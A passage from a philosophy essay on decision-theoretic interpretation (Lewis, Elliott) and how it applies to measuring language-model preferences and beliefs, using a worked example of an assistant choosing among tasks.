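Each set of credences adds up to 0.6, and the other 0.4 belongs to worlds in which the assistant does something else. To find the value of sending the proof, we average over the three worlds and divide by their total credence:

(0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.3 × 9) / 0.6 = 4.2 / 0.6 = 7

(0.3 × 7 + 0.3 × 7 + 0 × 5) / 0.6 = 4.2 / 0.6 = 7

If writing a poem has a value of 6 on both interpretations, the assistant proves the lemma on both. On the first, it thinks a seminar is the most likely audience for the proof and the best one. On the second, it is certain that no seminar will read the proof, and a seminar is the audience it would like least.

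New evidence cannot distinguish the two interpretations, because the assistant has the same experiences in all three worlds. Any observation either leaves all three open or rules all three out. Even a letter announcing the seminar wouldn't help, because the worlds in which the assistant receives it form a separate group, and an interpreter can rearrange the credences and values within that group in the same way.

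Lewis's remedy was to require the correct interpretation to fit well and also to give the agent attitudes that are reasonable for someone who has lived its life. If the assistant has often seen seminars discuss its proofs, the first interpretation is more reasonable than the second. Since both fit equally well, the second can never be correct. Lewis thought such requirements would probably narrow down the interpretations enough, but he said little about what they were. Adding them also means giving up the claim that choices alone determine beliefs and desires, since the interpreter now relies on her own idea of what is reasonable.

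The argument assumes that the assistant's basic values never change. Elliott points out that if values changed depending on beliefs, two interpretations could predict different choices later. For example, people may come to care more about a partner's welfare if they are confident that the relationship is loving. Elliott doubts that values change systematically enough to remove the problem.

The argument also interprets the agent's whole mental state at once. Suppose an investigator could separately identify the physical states that carry the assistant's credences and its values. Combining the first interpretation's credences with the second's values would give the proof a value of 6, while combining the second's credences with the first's values would give 4.5. In principle, such combinations could distinguish the two interpretations, but they could not rule out a third, which swaps "nobody"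 and "a whole seminar" so that the credences are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the values are 9, 6 and 3. It only moves the same numbers to different worlds, so it gives the same pattern of results. Looking inside the agent may therefore narrow the interpretations without leaving just one.

### A different menu or different evidence

Lewis's conclusion seems to contradict Ramsey's and Savage's theorems, which derive unique credences from preferences. Lewis used Jeffrey's theory, in which credences need not be unique, but Elliott notes that similar arguments work for other decision theories. He also doesn't think that impossible options, such as some of Savage's constant acts, are the main reason for the conflict. Even with as many options as we like, evidence about behaviour supplies a different kind of fact about choice from the kind the theorems need.

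Suppose the assistant ranks four tasks in the order A, B, C, D. When all four are available, it chooses A, so we don't learn whether it prefers B to C. To apply the theorems, we need to know what it would choose if only B and C were available. Lewis's interpreter knows what it would do if its *evidence* were different. To use that knowledge, she would need a case in which the assistant learns only that it will do either B or C.

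An assistant can't learn from ordinary experience that some options are unavailable without learning something else too. For example, it might read a message saying that A and D have been cancelled because a colleague urgently needs a sorted list. If it then chooses C, sorting a list, over B, writing a poem, we learn how it ranks the two tasks given the message, but it may have preferred the poem before reading the message.

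Adding options makes this harder, because each new comparison needs its own suitable evidence. In the extreme case, where the assistant could make any proposition true, it would always choose the possible world it ranked highest among those its evidence left open. Its choices under different evidence might reveal how it ranks complete worlds, but not how it ranks less specific propositions, such as rain and no rain. Those rankings also depend on how likely it thinks the worlds where each proposition is true are.

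Elliott argues that an interpreter can't just use facts about what the agent would choose from other menus, because changing the menu may also change the agent's beliefs. Someone deciding where to have dinner has many other options, such as singing a Springsteen ballad. Suppose instead that her only possible actions were the two that she now ranks 83rd and 84th out of 100. If she didn't know this, it would be hard to explain how her behaviour adjusted to it. If she did know, she would have to believe that the world works very differently from how she now thinks it does. Her choice would then reveal what she prefers given those beliefs, which might differ from what she prefers now.

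### How much the argument rules out

Elliott concedes that minor restrictions on a menu may hardly affect an agent's beliefs. An assistant that learns that it can only write poems or sort lists today doesn't have to revise its other beliefs about the world. The argument is therefore weak against experiments with a few ordinary tasks, and strongest against theorems that require preferences between any two acts. But the menus whose results an experimenter can most easily trust often confine credences and utilities only to wide ranges.

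She can reduce the problem by asking the assistant to state in advance what it would take from every menu of its tasks. She then draws one menu at random and carries out the assistant's answer for it. The assistant gives all its answers with the same evidence, and it learns nothing from the draw about the value of lemmas or lists. This works only if the assistant trusts her and considers each menu separately. It also covers only the menus she can actually offer, so it would not supply all the preferences that Savage's theorem requires.

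Elliott's aim also differs from the experimenter's. He asks whether an interpreter who starts with no assumptions about minds could work out an agent's beliefs and desires. An experimenter can assume that the assistant understands her question and that a cancelled task doesn't make poems less attractive. She can test the second assumption by giving different reasons for the cancellation. Her measurements depend on these assumptions as well as on the assistant's choices. This is normal in measurement, but it means her results don't support the view that choices alone settle what an agent believes and wants.

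### When a prompt sets the menu

Elliott's argument is about people, and its extension to language models here is an inference. In an experiment that asks one question per conversation, the prompt lists the model's options and is the only new evidence the model receives. Researchers therefore can't change the options without changing the evidence. Every such experiment records what a model does given different evidence, which is Lewis's kind of fact, but the theorems need choices from different sets of options given the same evidence.

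Researchers can observe responses from a model that would remain hypothetical for a person, because each conversation with a model starts from the same state. But the model may also infer something about its situation from each prompt. If asked whether to save ten lives or receive a car, it may infer that its moral values are being tested, which it would have no reason to infer from a choice between a car and a kayak. If these inferences change the model's beliefs, its choices from different pairs may form a cycle even though its preferences are consistent given any one set of beliefs.

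The results of Mazeika and colleagues limit how serious this can be. If every pair changed a model's beliefs in its own way, a single set of utilities could hardly have predicted GPT-4o's choices in new pairs so well. However, all the prompts could still produce the same belief, such as that the model is taking a test. The utilities would then be consistent, but they might describe only what the model prefers when it believes that. Researchers could check by listing all the outcomes in every prompt and saying that a random draw had selected two of them. The evidence in the prompts would still vary, but much less.

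Beliefs also determine what a model's options are. A model that answers "A" has chosen ten lives over a car only if it believes that writing the letter will affect the lives or the car. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by having models carry out the tasks they chose, so a model could expect to do what it picked.

### Do language models have stable dispositions to act?

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They divide the question into two parts. One is whether models have internal representations of the world, and they think the evidence that models do is strong. In one experiment, researchers trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A probe could read from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited that activity,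 the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

Goldstein and Levinstein reach no firm conclusion on whether models have robust dispositions to act. They reject the objection that producing text isn't enough to count as acting, since a person who could act only through text could still have beliefs and desires. They also find it natural to attribute beliefs and desires to coding agents, which divide a goal into smaller ones, write and test code, and change their plans when something fails. But the user sets a coding agent's goal, and the agent often starts each session without memories of earlier ones. Its behaviour may also come from a patchwork of training, system prompts and user instructions instead of a unified set of desires.

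They think instability may be the most serious threat, because a small change in a prompt can change what a model does. The evidence on stability is mixed, and they discuss two replies. One is that every conversation creates a different agent, so an agent playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poetry written in another conversation. The other is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, produces all the different answers, and that models do not always say what they believe.

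Both replies would complicate choice experiments. If each conversation is a separate agent, each answer that Mazeika and colleagues collected comes from a different agent, and the fitted utilities would describe a population of agents. If a model always aims to please the user, researchers would need to say in advance which answers the model expects will please the user, as with any claim that a preference depends on context.

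Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, start from a different kind of behaviour, the use of new names. Much of what a model writes might get its meaning from the people who wrote its training data, as a photocopy gets its meaning from the original. But a model can invent a name for something new and use it to refer to that thing, although no earlier author used the name that way. This would make sense if the model intended to refer to it. Interpretationists think a system has intentions if this hypothesis explains its behaviour well, so they can accept the explanation without claiming that the model is conscious.

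The case depends on interpretationism, and there are other explanations. Goldstein and Levinstein mention Mandelkern and Linzen's proposal that a model's words could have meaning without any psychology behind them, as long as the model belongs to our linguistic community.

Even if the case succeeds, it shows only that a model has some beliefs and desires, not which ones. Several sets of beliefs and desires might explain its behaviour equally well, as in the example of the three worlds. Elliott notes that philosophers usually say there is then no fact about which set is correct. If so, a model could want some outcomes more than others even if there were no exact rate at which it would exchange them.
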